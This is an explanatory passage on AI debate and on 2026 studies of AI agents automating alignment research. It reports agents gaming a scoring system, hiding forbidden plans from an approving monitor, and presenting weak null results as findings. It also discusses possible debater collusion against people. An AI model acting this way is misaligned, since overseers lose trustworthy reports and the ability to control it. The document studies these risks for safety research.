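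A board game shows why the second AI helps. Suppose a game lasts 20 moves with 10 options at each, and the question is whether the first player can force a win. There are 10²⁰ ways for the game to go, and checking them at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years. Instead, one AI claims that the first player can force a win and plays that side, while the other AI plays against it. If both play perfectly, the first player wins exactly when the claim is true, so the judge only has to watch 20 moves and see who won.

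The result shows that if people could train ideal debaters, they could get reliable answers to questions far beyond their own ability. It doesn't show how hard such debaters are to train, and playing a game like this ideally may take an enormous amount of computation. Irving, Christiano and Amodei also ran a small experiment in which two programs took turns revealing parts of a handwritten digit to a third, which had to identify it from six pixels. Debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Identifying digits is very different from judging research, though, and Carlsmith doubts that a large team of ordinary online workers could evaluate a new result in string theory even with AIs debating it for them. Debaters may also know things they can't express in human terms, as the predictor in ELK might.

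Experiments with people as the debaters revealed a more specific problem, which Beth Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI described in 2020 and called obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater defends a false conclusion with an argument of 200 small claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow. One is false, but neither debater knows which. The honest debater can tell that the conclusion is wrong, but if he challenges a claim at random, it will be true 199 times out of 200, and the judge will then side with his opponent. The judge can't simply let him win for insisting that there's a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest debater could then defeat any good long argument the same way.

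This problem doesn't contradict the theorem, because ideal debaters would find the false claim. But real debaters might not play well enough for the theorem to apply. The dishonest debater's strategy takes little computation, while the honest debater's reply may require more than anybody has.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras offered a partial solution in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One AI, the prover, breaks its argument into claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each claim and doesn't have to find the false one. In the example, it could give every claim a 99% chance of being true. If the claims are independent, the chance that all 200 are true is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the conclusion is probably false. The prover can then pick a claim, say whether its probability is too high or too low, and debate that. The prover gains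 nothing from this if it knows no more about the individual claims than the estimator does.

"Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate" proves that an honest debater can win using about as much computation as its opponent, but only under stability assumptions, which roughly require that small changes in the probabilities assigned to claims not greatly change the conclusion. An argument that depends on 200 independent claims all being true fails this test, because raising each claim's probability from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that all are true from 13% to 82%. An honest prover whose only argument for a true conclusion was of this kind might therefore be unable to defend it. It would need an argument less sensitive to small changes in probability, for example one that relied on several independent experiments. It is unknown whether the important conclusions in alignment research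 have such arguments.

Debate also relies on the two AIs remaining opponents. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently capable AIs to work out how to cooperate against people's interests. Rewarding each debater only when the other loses discourages this, but as with any training, it may not determine how the AIs behave when much more is at stake.

### Ten failures with scores

Two studies in 2026 tested how much research AI agents could do by themselves. In the first, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), working mainly at Anthropic, had agents look for training methods that reduce ten known kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, flattery, compliance with jailbreaks and hallucination. Each behaviour had tests that produced a score, so nobody had to judge whether an agent's idea was good.

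For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results. They read a survey of the literature, proposed methods, wrote them up, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. A separate program scored each trained model on three to five tests and discarded any method that clearly reduced the model's general ability. The agents weren't allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model or use the test questions.

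A method's score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that it closed. If a model got 60% on a test before training and 70% afterwards, the method had closed a quarter of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the tests with a geometric mean, which penalises uneven results. A method that closed 50% of the gap on two tests but only 2% on a third would score about 17%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%.

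For all ten failures, the best-scoring method beat the untrained model on an extra test that the agents never saw. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and to nearly all the conversations in which an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour. But the methods only mitigated the failures. In trials on flattery that removed parts of the system one at a time, the complete version closed less than a third of the gap.

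For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each devising methods for seven of the ten failures. They submitted 30 ideas. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Starting another set of runs from the human ideas didn't improve the agents' results.

Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to be too high. If all 150 methods were equally good and the scores had random errors of about two points, the highest would on average be about five points too high. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and preserved the model's general ability, so the agents had little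 to beat on those three. The study is therefore much better evidence that agents can search through many methods cheaply than that they have better ideas than people. The agents cost about $4 an hour to run, and the people were paid $150.

A monitoring program also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that had to approve it. None of the disguised plans ranked among the top three methods for the failure it targeted. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

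In another test, closer to a step from one generation to the next, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best used about 2,400 examples and brought the model to 65% on an automated audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is encouraging for Leike's plan, since a weaker model improved a stronger one with much less data than usual. But the stronger model was only slightly more capable (158 versus 156 on one index), and people had already identified the ten problems and built the audit that measured them.

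### Two papers rejected by experts

The second study used the same model for a less structured task. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when data in tables no longer matches what a model expects. The agents had six days, $3,000 to spend on the AI model, and further credits for experiments. One of each paper's original authors then reviewed the result as they would a conference submission.

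They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering, reviewed the literature, fixed broken software and run hundreds of experiments, and their first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers. But they dropped their more ambitious ideas after small, weak tests, and then presented the lack of a result as a finding. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both agents finished with more than half of their AI model budget unspent.

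The agents could also ask for reviews of their drafts, including from an AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. Across about fifteen rounds, it never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts made later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues see the reviewer's performance as a sign that AI may be better at judging research than at producing it, which is what Leike's plan requires. They add that they can't be sure, because a reviewer that rejected everything would also have been right about both papers.

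The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers. The researchers repeated one of the experiments with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in nearly all the same ways. They plan to try again with newer models. Their results apply to mid-2026 systems, and AI abilities may improve quickly. Unlike Chen and colleagues, they found no significant cheating, though some of their collaborators thought that settling early for a negative result came close.

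### What the tests covered

Carlsmith distinguishes three ways of evaluating research: watching a number go up, examining experiments as scientists normally do, and thinking about arguments that no experiment can yet test. The study by Chen and colleagues covers the first, and they deliberately avoided problems such as ELK, which have no accepted score. The study by Kirgis and colleagues covers some of the second, but neither of its two questions was about making AI safe, and only the one about personas is close to alignment research. Neither study tested whether an AI could do the third, for example by working out whether a training method that works on today's models would still work on one able to seize power.

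Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that many tasks in alignment research are hard to supervise because there is no clear way to score them. They say AI helpers could therefore produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment of a new system even if they aren't scheming, and people might release a misaligned AI because of it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that developers can measure AI's abilities by outcomes such as revenue and can recover from mistakes in improving them, whereas alignment relies on fallible judgement and one mistake may be irreversible. On this view, automation could speed up work on building powerful AI more than work on making it safe.

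In the five-generation example, suppose the 300 researcher-years needed to align the second generation consist of 200 years of scored experiments and 100 years of arguments that nobody can test. The first helper might supply 300 years' worth of reliable experiments but only 20 of reliable arguments. That totals 320 years, more than the 300 needed, but the 100 extra years of experiments don't replace the 80 missing years of arguments. People will have to do those 80 years themselves unless the helper can use some of its surplus to find better ways of checking arguments, as Carlsmith hopes.
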